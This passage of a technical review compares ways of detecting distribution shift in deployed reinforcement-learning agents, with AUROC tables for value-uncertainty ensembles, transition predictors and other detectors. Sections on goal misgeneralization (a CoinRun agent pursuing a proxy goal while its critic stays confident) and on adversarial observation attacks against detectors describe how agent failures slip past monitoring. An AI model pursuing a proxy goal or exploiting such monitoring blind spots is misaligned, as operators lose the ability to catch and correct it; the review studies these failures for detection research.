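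Sedlmeier's and Charpentier's results for ensembles may conflict because the ensembles behaved differently in familiar states. A detector needs low disagreement in familiar states and high disagreement in unfamiliar ones. In Sedlmeier's grid world, bootstrap uncertainty on the normal grid fell during training, which widened the gap in uncertainty between that grid and the most altered one. In Charpentier's experiments, the ensemble's uncertainty in the training environment rose or did not settle.

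Two details of those experiments could explain this. The cart-pole agents stored only the latest 1,000 transitions, which is five full episodes at the 200-step limit, so the networks may have forgotten familiar states. The predicted returns also grew as the agents improved, which can raise the absolute disagreement. If networks typically differ by 2% of the return, the variance of their predictions is about 0.13 when the pole falls after 20 steps, but 3.0 when it stays up for 200. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but researchers could check the first by enlarging the memory and the second by dividing the disagreement by the predicted return.

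Which states count as familiar also depends on the training stage because PPO discards old data. Bykovets and colleagues therefore count only states near the current policy's usual path as familiar. Once a robot walks well, the stumbles from early in its training may no longer qualify. An alarm during a stumble could then be correct for the current network, even though such states occurred in training.

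### Lost return or only novelty

An operator usually cares more about whether the agent will perform badly than whether its surroundings are new. Sedlmeier and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether uncertainty tracks performance. Across versions of the grid world and LunarLander, bootstrap uncertainty rose as average return fell. With concrete dropout, uncertainty dropped sharply between the second and third changes to the grid, even though return also fell.

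The relation between disagreement and lower returns could still reflect novelty alone. Each change makes the task both less familiar and harder for the trained agent, so any measure that rises with novelty will correlate with lower returns. A stronger test would compare episodes within one version of the grid. If the episodes with the highest disagreement also had the lowest returns, disagreement would help predict failure even when the size of the change is held constant.

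The other studies cannot separate the two explanations either. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro kept only versions in which the agent failed, so every unfamiliar case was also a failure. An agent that sees only noise cannot act competently. The unfamiliar Atari screens came from human play, so the agent earned no return on them. When Charpentier and colleagues altered the physics, agents that sampled actions from their epistemic uncertainty still earned high rewards, so an alarm there would have indicated novelty without failure.

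### Evidence from small simulations

Small simulations let researchers control the shift and train many agents with little compute. They are also good at exposing weaknesses. If an ensemble cannot distinguish pure noise from a balanced pole, an engineer has good reason to distrust the same kind of ensemble in a car until someone explains the failure.

Success on a small grid may not carry over to a task like driving. The training grid in the 2020 study has 20 possible starting squares and 20 possible goals, so 10,000 episodes cover each of the 400 combinations about 25 times. This repetition creates a sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar states. A car almost never receives the same camera image twice, so its detector has to separate the differences that matter from those that don't.

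The networks in the grid world are also small, with two hidden layers of 64 units. A large image-processing network may be insensitive to an important change in ways that these networks are not. The robot and Atari tests come closer to that setting, but they use deliberate changes and recorded levels, so they cannot establish how often an alarm would sound during months of ordinary operation, when real shifts are rare and most unusual observations are harmless.

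## Which shifts does value uncertainty miss, and when does it raise false alarms?

With any estimator, value uncertainty can stay low after a shift or rise when there has been none. Prashant and colleagues classify the possible cases using two detectors. One measures the variance of the value estimate, and the other measures how probable the latest transition was under the training dynamics. The table gives their label for each combination of results, with an example from the tasks described earlier.

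| Value uncertainty | Latest transition | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Unlikely | OOD | A collision throws the pole into a position that training never covered |
| High | Likely | Familiar | A car enters a bridge whose far half is missing from the training data |
| Low | Unlikely | OOD | A longer pole stands upright and responds too weakly to a push |
| Low | Likely | Familiar | The training pole balances as usual |

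The two detectors give different results at the entrance to the bridge. Prashant and colleagues argue that high uncertainty after a likely transition must come from unfamiliar states further ahead, because the Bellman equation carries their uncertainty back. An alarm there would then be an early warning, although an evaluation that labels the entrance "familiar" would count it as false. This explanation assumes an accurate measure of epistemic uncertainty. Return spread is also high in a familiar but windy place, and dropout can give a high variance wherever predicted returns are large, even when nothing unfamiliar lies ahead.

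An unlikely transition with low value uncertainty can have two causes. The dynamics may have changed, as with the longer pole, in which case value uncertainty has missed a real shift. Or the familiar dynamics may be very random. When wind blows leaves past a camera, any particular next image is improbable, yet the return can be almost certain. Prashant and colleagues' broad definition of OOD includes this case. But if a shift requires something to differ from training, low value uncertainty is correct here, and the transition detector raises a false alarm.

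### A new pole in a familiar position

Under the standard cart-pole equations, one push changes the angular speed of a motionless, upright pole by 0.29 radians per second. If the pole is twice as long, the change is 0.15. With a model of the training dynamics, the prediction error would be detectable after a single step. But 0.15 is an ordinary angular speed for the training pole, and value uncertainty depends only on the observation, so it is the same for both poles in that state.

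Adding the action as an input doesn't help, because the network receives the push the agent chose but not its effect. If a wiring fault reverses the motor, the network still evaluates the push the agent chose.

An agent that corrects for a slightly longer pole may never reach the unfamiliar states that would raise value uncertainty, but then the missed alarm does no harm. A missed alarm is more worrying when a heavy load slowly overheats a robot's motors, because the robot can walk with familiar joint positions and speeds until a motor fails.

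One partial remedy is to give each network in the ensemble several recent observations and actions. The inputs then include the weak response to the push, so the ensemble could disagree about the sequence even if every position in it is familiar from training. But the networks must also be sensitive to such sequences, and training on a single pole length does little to make them so.

Danesh and colleagues conclude that the variance of an ensemble of critics will reliably detect changed dynamics, but their theoretical argument doesn't establish this. They give a lower bound on how much the true Q-values change when a physical parameter leaves its training range. Frozen critics have had no training on the new dynamics, so the bound doesn't imply that their predictions will diverge from one another.

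Danesh and colleagues' experiments suggest only that ensembles can learn to react to changed dynamics if engineers can guess the kind of change beforehand and simulate it. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, they widened the range of body masses in training to five and then ten times the normal mass. At each stage, they checked whether critic variance separated masses inside the range from masses outside it. Two existing ensemble methods failed, a third succeeded after the first widening but rarely after the second, and a fourth worked well only before any widening. Their own critics, which incur a penalty for accurate predictions on data from altered simulators, separated the masses at every stage.

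Critic variance also exceeded the threshold on ten recorded runs of a real robot when the training simulator varied the robot's load between −1 and 1 kg. After further training with loads between −3 and 3 kg, the variance fell below a recalculated threshold. Mass may not be the only reason for the initially high variance, because the recordings also reflected every other difference between the simulator and the real robot.

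Prashant and colleagues found that on Ant, a dropout-based detector had an AUROC of 0.877 for rarely visited states but 0.376 for changes in motor strength. They also say this method cannot detect random changes to the agent's actions, but they did not test this.

### The same states with different rewards

Value uncertainty can miss a change in reward entirely. Suppose a frozen cart-pole agent is deployed where only steps near the centre of the track earn a point. It receives the same observations as before, takes the same actions and drops the pole just as often. Its value uncertainty therefore has the same distribution as before, so the AUROC is 0.5 with any estimator. Every detector that monitors only states, actions or transitions also has an AUROC of 0.5. Prashant and colleagues assume that the reward for each state stays the same in deployment, so their table would put this shift under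 "low" and "likely" and label it familiar.

Operators don't need an alarm when they change the reward on purpose, which is arguably the usual case. An alarm would be more useful when their priorities drift and nobody updates the agent, for instance when customers of a delivery service start to care more about damage than speed. If the deployed agent still receives rewards, comparing them with the expected rewards could reveal the change without any uncertainty estimate.

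### Confident about the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains capable in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which only reaching a coin earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places and kept the reward rule the same, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, as if that earned the points.

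The critic also failed to generalize. Langosco and colleagues compared its output on images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The predicted value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. Apparently the policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall.

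Langosco and colleagues did not measure the critic's uncertainty, but an ensemble of critics would disagree here only if some networks had learned "reach the coin" and others "reach the end." The two rules predict the same returns in training, so the data cannot distinguish them, and an ideal ensemble would include both. Suppose the coin is 5 steps away and the end of the level is 60. With γ = 0.99, a 10-point reward is worth 9.5 now if the coin earns it and 5.5 if the end does. If half the networks have learned each rule, the variance of their value estimates is about 4. If only one in ten has learned the coin rule, the variance is about 1.5, and if none has, it is zero.

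An ensemble of value networks could realistically show no disagreement here. The misdirected behaviour recurred across training runs with different random seeds, so networks that differ only in their seeds could all learn to value the end of the level.

A later CoinRun study, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), tested uncertainty about actions instead of values. The agent could call an expert when it was uncertain what to do, but it rarely did so near the misplaced coin. Most calls came at the far wall, after the agent had already missed the coin.

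To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers in the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. A controller that received the screen image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A controller that received only the agent's internal features called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, usually near ledges. They conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. This evidence is indirect, because the features may contain a weak trace of the coin that the controller did not learn to use if ledges were an easier cue. But if they are right, no set of value heads built on those features could react to the coin.

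An agent may pursue a wrong goal consistently, so erratic behaviour is not a dependable sign of one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach either one target object in a maze or two different targets in successive stages. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and fitted one score per object for each agent. In 90% of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences even in situations that training had not covered. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second. Networks with different training histories might therefore disagree where networks with the same history agree, though Brown and Young did not examine critics.

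A more direct remedy is training data that separate the two goals. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere in the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) suggests that several other ways of choosing training levels may help to the extent that they include situations where the true goal and its substitute differ.

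Another option is to create the disagreement deliberately. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that keeps learning in the new levels without receiving rewards there. The agent forms two hypotheses about what earns the reward, and a human chooses between them. Unlike an ordinary ensemble, this method doesn't depend on random seeds to produce both hypotheses, but it needs experience of the new levels.

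### Noise, faulty sensors and attacks

Observation errors can raise or lower value uncertainty, depending on whether they move the observation away from the training data or towards it. Strong noise often raises it. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, trained an ensemble of quantile critics to run a simulated electricity network and measured uncertainty by comparing the critics quantile by quantile, as the epistemic estimate of Clements and colleagues does. This uncertainty rose clearly above its normal level when Zhang added random noise to the observations and when patterns of demand and sunshine were unfamiliar.

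This result and the earlier ones on noisy Pong images are evidence against Prashant and colleagues' general claim that value-uncertainty methods cannot detect perturbations. However, the alarm does not identify which component has changed, and Wibowo and colleagues describe identifying it from interaction data alone as an open problem.

Value uncertainty can miss a sensor that sticks at a normal reading. If all four cart-pole sensors freeze while the pole is upright, the agent keeps receiving one of its most familiar observations as the pole falls, so value uncertainty stays low.

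Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that real faults often persist over time. Dirt on a lens distorts one image after another in a similar way, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly added fresh noise at every step or made a constant change such as stronger gravity. They generate lasting errors with a rule of this form:

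error now = φ × previous error + new noise

Prior work found that leading detectors missed observation errors that are correlated over time. A value network that processes one observation at a time has a similar weakness. Suppose the agent trained with independent noise, and each error in deployment is φ = 0.95 times the previous error plus new noise. If the new noise has about a tenth of the variance of the training noise, the total error has the same variance as in training, so no single error looks unusual. Value uncertainty then rises only if the drifting errors lead the agent into unfamiliar states.

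An attacker can look for small, harmful errors. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) notes that accurate values on clean observations do not guarantee a good action on a slightly altered observation, and that a small change at a critical state can change an episode's outcome. The altered observation may be so close to the training data that a measure of unfamiliarity barely changes.

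Zhang tested false sensor readings designed to make the critics predict lower returns or higher costs. Uncertainty generally rose as the attacker refined the readings, especially when the attacker had full access to the network. When the attacker could only query the agent, uncertainty rose at several hours of the simulated day, but in a different pattern. The attacks were not designed to keep uncertainty low, so they are weak evidence of whether the alarm would detect an attacker who knows about it.

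In *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023) tested a different kind of detector, which examines how the policy's loss changes around an observation. They report that it remained effective in Atari games against attacks optimised to evade it. Value uncertainty would have to pass a similar test before operators could rely on it against attackers.

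### False alarms from familiar risks

Return spread can raise a false alarm in any familiar state that is risky, as with the windy cart, whose return variance is about 590. Defenders of value uncertainty reply that measuring disagreement between networks avoids these false alarms, because the networks can all predict the same wide distribution.

That reply holds when data are plentiful. If each network estimates the average from its own n returns with variance σ², value disagreement is about σ²/n. Disagreement is then 0.59 both after 1,000 visits to the windy state and after ten visits to a calm state with variance 5.9. Both values are correct measures of uncertainty about the average return, but an alarm based on disagreement cannot distinguish the unfamiliar calm state from the familiar windy one.

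Zhang's results partly support the defenders' reply, because the estimate of ordinary risk rose as the simulated electricity network became more random. But the reply also depends on disagreement staying level as randomness grows, and the experiment did not measure disagreement.

Unfamiliarity can also make a state look riskier than it is, because Zhang estimates risk by averaging the variances of the individual critics' return predictions. For the earlier pair of predictions, (9, 10, 10, 11) and (0, 4, 16, 20), this method gives a risk of 34.25 and an epistemic uncertainty of 14.6, although the total variance is only 34.25. Both figures include the critics' disagreement about the shape of the distribution.

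### False alarms from large rewards

Large penalties magnify small disagreements between critics. In Zhang's larger test network, the penalty for a failed power-flow calculation is one million, before training applies a further weight to it. If two critics' implied probabilities of such a failure differ by one in a thousand, their predicted penalties differ by 1,000. A familiar state where that failure is possible could therefore set off a false alarm.

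Rescaling the uncertainty solves part of the problem. Zhang notes that raw uncertainty is not comparable between independently trained ensembles, so he calibrates the alarm separately for each one. Zhang also rewards the critics for giving different average predictions, even on familiar data, so the normal level of disagreement depends on a training setting.

Calibrating each ensemble separately corrects for differences between ensembles, but not between states. Dividing the variance by the square of the predicted return makes states more comparable, but it fails when the predicted return is close to zero, because even a trivial disagreement then produces a very large ratio.

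### Should an alarm ignore harmless changes?

A new colour of car or a slightly longer pole may have no effect on the return. Whether value uncertainty should rise in such cases depends on what the operator wants to know. Charpentier and colleagues argue that no agent can generalize to every new environment, so its uncertainty should be higher where it fails to generalize. On this view, an alarm is working properly if it stays off during a harmless shift.

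Zhang provides evidence from one simulated network that disagreement can track harm more closely than novelty does. Across shifted episodes, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.61 with lost reward (1 means an identical ordering and 0 means no relation). Four detectors that measured how unusual the policy's features were had correlations between −0.22 and −0.16, although they separated shifted from normal episodes almost as well as disagreement did. Disagreement also had a correlation of 0.46 with the added penalty for violating the network's limits, compared with 0.04 to 0.11 for the other four.

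Danesh and colleagues also report that critic variance fell as returns rose over three phases of training. But each phase added training in conditions closer to the test environment, which could have caused both changes.

Harmless novelty can raise value uncertainty. Critics trained only on grey roads may disagree about a red road even if the car drives well on it. If engineers know that colour is irrelevant, they can reduce this disagreement by training on roads of many colours. Rare events are a borderline case. If an ambulance appears in one training scene in ten thousand, an alarm at the next ambulance wrongly signals distribution shift, but it may correctly indicate that the agent lacks experience with ambulances.

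The argument that value uncertainty rightly ignores harmless changes assumes that the agent has learned which changes are harmless. In CoinRun, the coin's position had no discernible effect on the critic's predictions, because the end of the level had predicted the reward just as well in training. Low value uncertainty therefore does not distinguish a feature that never matters from one that was only redundant in training.

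Some operators also need to detect changes before the return falls. Zhang gives the examples of ageing cables and corroding connectors, whose small effects accumulate and often look like random noise. An alarm that goes off only after performance suffers is of little use for planning repairs. The return also covers only what the designer chose to reward. If a cleaning robot begins to scratch floors and its reward has no penalty for scratches, its value estimates will not indicate that the change is harmful.

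## How does value uncertainty compare with other detectors?

Value uncertainty performs well compared with other detectors when an agent reaches unfamiliar states, but poorly when the dynamics change. Most other detectors monitor signals such as the next state, the pattern of recent observations or the reward, and many need no access to the agent's networks. Few studies have compared value uncertainty with these detectors directly. The broadest comparison used one of the weaker methods of estimating value disagreement, and no comparison included return spread.

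### Predicting the next state

A transition predictor learns what normally follows each state, then compares its prediction with what happens. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built one called RIQN from an implicit quantile network. It predicts quantiles of the next observation rather than the return, and its warning is based on prediction error rather than the width of the predicted distribution. To score a step, the detector draws eight samples from each of five separately trained models and averages their distances from the observation that follows.

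RIQN needs a lot of data. Danesh and Fern recorded 10,000 normal runs of a trained agent in each of seven simulated tasks, then introduced faults at random moments in new runs. With corrupted sensors, RIQN's AUROC was at least 0.979 in six tasks and 0.740 in the seventh. With changed dynamics, such as wind or altered gravity, its AUROC was between 0.783 and 0.867. Slow sensor drift was easier to detect when the models predicted 10 or 20 steps ahead, because sensors drift very little in a single step.

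The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), introduced by Haider and colleagues in 2023, predicts the next state from the current state and action. It also draws samples, but it uses the smallest error among them as its score instead of the average. The difference matters in random environments. Suppose the wind always moves the pole one unit left or right, with equal probability, and a perfect model draws half its samples from each side. The average error is 1 whether the pole moves right, as it often should, or stays still, which should never happen. The smallest error is 0 for the normal move and 1 for the impossible one. Nasvytis and colleagues report that PEDM and RIQN tied on Danesh and Fern's tests, and that PEDM did better on almost all of Haider and colleagues' tests with altered dynamics.

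Prashant and colleagues built their detector, COTD, from five conditional variational autoencoders. Each compresses the next state into a short code, then reconstructs it from that code and the current state. The autoencoders reconstruct common transitions accurately and rare ones poorly, and COTD raises an alarm only if all five errors are too large. An unfamiliar state should therefore trigger an alarm even if the physics haven't changed, because the autoencoders were trained on few transitions from that state. A flexible autoencoder may also reconstruct some abnormal states accurately, which could cause COTD to miss them.

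Some agents learn a predictive model of their environment, called a world model, in order to plan. Such an agent can monitor its own surprise:

surprise = −log p(next state | state, action)

The surprise is 0.7 for a next state that the model gave probability 0.5, and 6.9 for one it gave probability 0.001. Agents without a world model can use a separately trained predictor. ACTI-Forward, a detector that Mittag and colleagues tested in November 2026, uses such a predictor. It measures how far the surprise is above or below its normal level for that step of an episode, then averages this distance over the last 20 steps.

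### Disagreement or error

Value disagreement depends only on the current state and action, so it cannot detect that an action had an unexpected effect. An experiment by Mittag and colleagues gives some idea of how much this matters, although their networks predict states, not values. They compared a detector that measures disagreement among several next-state predictions with one that measures the error of a single prediction. When they exaggerated every movement in LunarLander, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.536 and prediction error had one of 0.686. On Acrobot, the scores were 0.587 and 0.868. An ensemble's predictions can therefore disagree little more than usual even when a single network's prediction is clearly wrong.

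A prediction error can be computed only after the agent acts, whereas value disagreement is available beforehand, when the agent could still choose differently.

### Patterns across many steps

DEXTER, a detector by Nasvytis and colleagues, looks for unusual patterns in the last ten observations. For each observed variable, it computes many statistics, such as the number of peaks, the median and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate these ten observations from the rest, with fewer splits meaning they are more unusual. DEXTER needs only observations recorded during normal operation, not actions, rewards or access to the agent's networks.

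To test the detector on noise that persists over time, its designers trained agents with independent noise at every step. Partway through each test episode, they correlated the noise from one step to the next without changing its overall size. The ranges in the table cover different noise levels and two correlation patterns. Reacher is a simulated robot arm.

| Where the noise enters | Task | DEXTER AUROC | PEDM AUROC |
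|---|---|---|---|
| The observation is nothing but noise | Artificial time series | 0.83–0.89 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Added to the observation | CartPole | 0.81–0.93 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Added to the observation | Acrobot | 0.71–0.99 | 0.50–0.57 |
| Added to the observation | Reacher | 0.60–0.97 | 0.50–0.87 |
| Added to the state itself | CartPole | 0.73–0.88 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Added to the state itself | Reacher | 0.51–0.70 | 0.50–0.55 |

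The artificial time series shows why PEDM fails. If the training noise is independent, the best prediction of the next value is the average, so correlated noise of the same size produces prediction errors no larger than usual.

On more conventional faults, such as a constant push or a heavier body, the ranking depends on severity. DEXTER scored higher than PEDM in nine of ten minor cases, but PEDM scored higher in nine of ten severe ones. In the severe CartPole cases, PEDM scored between 0.90 and 1.00 and DEXTER between 0.55 and 0.71. DEXTER has to fill a window before it can recognise a new pattern, and a badly disturbed pole may fall before then.

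Much simpler statistics may be enough to detect distribution shift. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only an episode's mean and a measure of the episode's similarity to a summary of the training data. It reports accuracy about five percentage points above strong existing detectors, with roughly 600 times less computation.

### Distances, policies and rewards

Another approach measures how far the current state is from normal ones. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account which variables usually move together:

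d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of normal states. Suppose that under a trained agent, a leaning pole is usually already moving back towards upright, so that angle and angular velocity have a correlation of −0.9. With both variables scaled to a variance of 1, a pole leaning by 1 and returning at speed 1 has a distance of about 1.0. A pole leaning by 1 and still falling at speed 1 has a distance of about 4.5, although each reading is ordinary by itself.

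This detector needs only normal states and takes a fraction of a microsecond to run, but it does poorly when the states remain plausible. Mittag and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.504 for delayed observations in LunarLander and about 0.54 for exaggerated movements in both LunarLander and Acrobot. Engineers can also compute the distance from the agent's hidden features, which suits image-based agents but requires access to the network. Like value uncertainty, this version misses changes that the features don't capture.

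Policy entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

With two actions, policy entropy is 0.69 if the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and 0.06 if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. Using entropy to detect shift assumes that an agent in unfamiliar conditions will have no clear preference between actions. In the cart-pole task, however, entropy may be high in the most familiar state, when the pole is almost upright, because either push will do. It may drop when the pole is falling, because the correct push is obvious. Computing entropy requires no extra training data, but it requires a policy that outputs probabilities, which a DQN agent doesn't have.

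Reward tests, such as the one Greenberg and Mannor developed, check whether the agent earns less than it used to. They need only a record of normal rewards and continued access to rewards after deployment. When Mittag and colleagues changed only the rewards, none of their main detectors' scores changed. A control detector that did receive rewards had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.96, depending on the size of the change.

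Noise makes small declines in reward slow to detect. If the reward varies independently from step to step with a standard deviation of 1, a drop of 0.1 in its average takes about 900 steps to reach three standard errors. On the cart-pole task, a reward test cannot detect a shift until the pole falls, because every step before that earns one point.

### Five detectors on four tasks

Prashant and colleagues provide the main direct comparison. In each of four tasks, they ran 1,000 unaltered episodes, 500 episodes with randomly disturbed actions, and 500 episodes with randomized physical parameters such as gravity, mass or motor strength. They used the unaltered episodes to test detection of unfamiliar states and to count false alarms.

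The value-uncertainty detector was UBOOD, Sedlmeier and colleagues' framework, with Monte Carlo dropout as its estimator. Another detector used DropConnect. The dashes mark tests the researchers skipped because they considered a detector unsuited to that kind of shift.

| Shift | Task | UBOOD (dropout) | DropConnect | COTD | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar states | LunarLander | 0.850 | 0.610 | 0.852 | – | – |
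| Unfamiliar states | Ant | 0.877 | 0.606 | 0.936 | – | – |
| Unfamiliar states | Pendulum | 0.823 | 0.598 | 0.797 | – | – |
| Unfamiliar states | CartPole | 0.755 | 0.694 | 0.771 | – | – |
| Changed parameters | LunarLander | 0.583 | 0.548 | 0.714 | 0.632 | 0.581 |
| Changed parameters | Ant | 0.376 | 0.641 | 0.860 | 0.853 | 0.512 |
| Changed parameters | Pendulum | 0.614 | 0.625 | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.579 |
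| Changed parameters | CartPole | 0.669 | 0.750 | 0.737 | 0.647 | 0.633 |

On unfamiliar states, UBOOD was close to COTD in LunarLander and CartPole, slightly ahead in Pendulum and behind in Ant. On changed parameters, it trailed COTD in every task, by 0.07 to 0.48. With random disturbances to the actions, DEXTER did best in three tasks and COTD did best in LunarLander. The researchers did not test UBOOD on these disturbances, so it is unknown whether the disturbances led the agent into states where UBOOD's uncertainty would have risen.

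The paper also gives each detector an overall score, but these scores are misleading because they are calculated differently. COTD's is the plain average of its scores for unfamiliar states and changed environments. UBOOD's is a plain average only in Ant. In the other three tasks, it is close to an average that counts unfamiliar states twice, which favours UBOOD. In LunarLander, for example, the plain average is 0.72 but the overall score is 0.761. The overall scores for PEDM and DEXTER leave out unfamiliar states.

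### A weak version of value uncertainty

Dropout was an unfortunate choice, since Sedlmeier and colleagues had themselves found that bootstrapped heads worked much better on their grid world and on LunarLander. In the CartPole tests by Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, dropout's average was close to UBOOD's 0.669, while the ensemble averaged 0.883 with a longer pole and 0.772 with ten times the normal gravity. Those tests included only changes that made the agent fail, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that an ensemble might have narrowed the gap with COTD in CartPole, where even DropConnect was slightly ahead of it.

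The AUROC of 0.376 in Ant probably reflects dropout more than value uncertainty in general. If the altered motors made the robot walk badly, its predicted returns may have fallen, and dropout's variance may have fallen with them. Reversing the alarm so that low variance triggers it would give an AUROC of 0.624, but an operator could not have known in advance to do this.

The good scores on unfamiliar states are also questionable. Prashant and colleagues compared frequently visited states with predictable transitions to rarely visited states with highly random ones. A detector that responded only to randomness could do well on this test without recognising unfamiliarity. Some of the unfamiliar states were also easy to identify, such as the high-speed states in Pendulum and LunarLander, which a simple speed threshold would flag.

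Some of the altered environments, however, barely differed from the original. Motor strength in Ant ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, so if the researchers sampled it uniformly, about a fifth of the values were within 10% of normal. Such small changes would lower every detector's score, so they do not explain why UBOOD trailed COTD. The results suggest that dropout-based uncertainty is a poor detector of changed dynamics. How far a good ensemble would fall behind COTD is unknown.

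### Value disagreement in video streaming

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) tested ensembles against a different kind of detector in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent chose the picture quality for each segment of a streamed video, based on recent network conditions. They used six datasets of network speeds, two recorded on mobile networks and four artificial, which gave 30 mismatched pairs of training and deployment conditions.

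The researchers compared three detectors: novelty in recent network speeds, disagreement among five policies, and disagreement among five value networks. Whenever a detector raised an alarm, a simple rule took over from the agent. The researchers set the thresholds so that all three detectors gave the same viewing quality under training conditions, then compared viewing quality under other conditions. The results therefore measure how useful each detector's alarms were, not how well the detector classified individual states.

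Novelty detection had the best average and worst-case results. Value disagreement had the highest maximum and a median similar to novelty detection's. Policy disagreement did so badly in some conditions that its average was below that of choosing picture quality at random. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five agents had learned different but equally good policies, which disagreed even in familiar conditions, so the threshold had to be set higher.

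All five value networks estimated the returns of the same agent. In the robot and Atari tests of Bykovets and colleagues, separately trained networks each estimated the return of their own policy, which may explain why value disagreement worked less well there than here. A fair test of value disagreement should use several estimates of the same policy's return.

Novelty detection had an advantage in this comparison because its input was the mean and standard deviation of recent network speeds, and the researchers changed network speed. An engineer who does not know what will change cannot choose the input so well. The value alarm could also have missed disagreement that was high but steady, because it responded to fluctuations in disagreement over the last five steps, not to its level.

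Novelty detection took under eight seconds to train, compared with about four hours for a value function and eight hours for an agent. Each of the three signals took at most 4 milliseconds to compute per decision, which is negligible for a video player that makes a decision every few seconds.

### Comparisons from 2026

The most careful comparison of the other detectors is the November 2026 study by Mittag and colleagues, which corrects for score drift within normal episodes. The table gives the average AUROC over four faults that the researchers could test in all six tasks: sensor noise, missing readings, an abrupt shift in the readings and a stuck motor.

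| Detector | AUROC | Median scoring time per step |
|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 1.7 microseconds |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 222 microseconds |
| Error of one next-state model | 0.911 | 0.6 microseconds |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 18 milliseconds |
| Disagreement among next-state models | 0.864 | 2.9 microseconds |
| Distance from normal state-action pairs | 0.862 | 0.3 microseconds |
| Mahalanobis distance from normal states | 0.827 | 0.04 microseconds |
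| Estimated density of normal states | 0.715 | 38 microseconds |

ACTI extends ACTI-Forward with a second model that predicts the previous state from the next one. This brought no measurable benefit, so Mittag and colleagues recommend ACTI-Forward. Its advantage over PEDM seems to come mainly from averaging over recent steps and correcting for the normal course of an episode. Both would be easy to apply to value disagreement, but nobody seems to have tested them there.

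ACTI's lead was largest for the weakest faults, where it scored 0.923, compared with 0.827 for PEDM and 0.780 for DEXTER. Nasvytis and colleagues, however, found that DEXTER outperformed PEDM on most minor faults. The two studies used different faults and scoring methods, so the ranking of these detectors on weak faults is unsettled.

The detectors needed 70 normal episodes per agent, including those used to set thresholds, compared with RIQN's 10,000. The detectors will need more in environments more varied than these simulations.

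The study also casts doubt on older scores. Danesh and Fern, like Nasvytis and colleagues, compared steps before a fault with later steps of the same episode. When Mittag and colleagues treated a normal episode as if a fault had occurred partway through, eight of their fifteen detectors still distinguished the steps before the supposed fault from those after it. PEDM was among the eight, so some of its high scores in earlier work may partly reflect normal changes over the course of an episode.

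### Which detector suits which shift

The ranges for UBOOD, COTD, PEDM and DEXTER on unfamiliar states and changed dynamics come from the comparison by Prashant and colleagues, which used the same tasks for all four. The other entries come from separate experiments or follow from how the detector works.

| Detector | Needs from the agent | Unfamiliar states | Changed dynamics | Corrupted observations | Changed rewards |
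|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return spread | One return distribution | Not compared | Rose for large changes in one agent | Not compared | Misses |
| Value disagreement | Several value estimates | 0.755–0.877 with dropout | 0.376–0.669 with dropout, higher with some ensembles | Mixed results | Misses |
| COTD | Nothing | 0.771–0.936 | 0.696–0.860 | Not compared | Misses |
| PEDM | Nothing | Can miss if the physics is unchanged | 0.632–0.853 | Good for sudden errors, poor for most time-correlated noise | Misses |
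| DEXTER | Nothing | Not compared | 0.512–0.633 | Good for most time-correlated noise | Misses |
| Distance from normal states | Nothing, or hidden features | Well suited | Near chance if states stay plausible | Good if readings leave their normal range | Misses |
| Policy entropy or disagreement | Action probabilities | Unreliable | Poor in video streaming | Unreliable | Misses |
| Reward test | Rewards after deployment | Only if reward falls | Only if reward falls | Only if reward falls | Detects large changes |

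"Nothing" means the detector needs no access to the agent's networks, though it still needs recorded observations and, for PEDM, actions. If the main concern is worn motors or altered physics, a transition predictor is the better choice, and it also works when the operator cannot inspect the agent's networks. Value disagreement is most useful when the physics is stable but the agent may reach unfamiliar states.

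### Combining a value signal with a transition signal

A value signal does not detect a longer pole while it stands upright, and a transition signal gives no warning at the entrance to a bridge whose far half is missing from the training data. An alarm triggered by either signal could cover both cases.

Mittag and colleagues came closest to testing this idea and found no gain. They averaged ACTI's score with a measure of how far the state and action were from normal ones. Overall, AUROC fell by 0.001 and the alarm came almost five steps later. However, all four faults in the main comparison disrupted the transitions themselves, so ACTI could already detect them. They did not test an agent that reaches unfamiliar states under normal physics, where a second signal should help.

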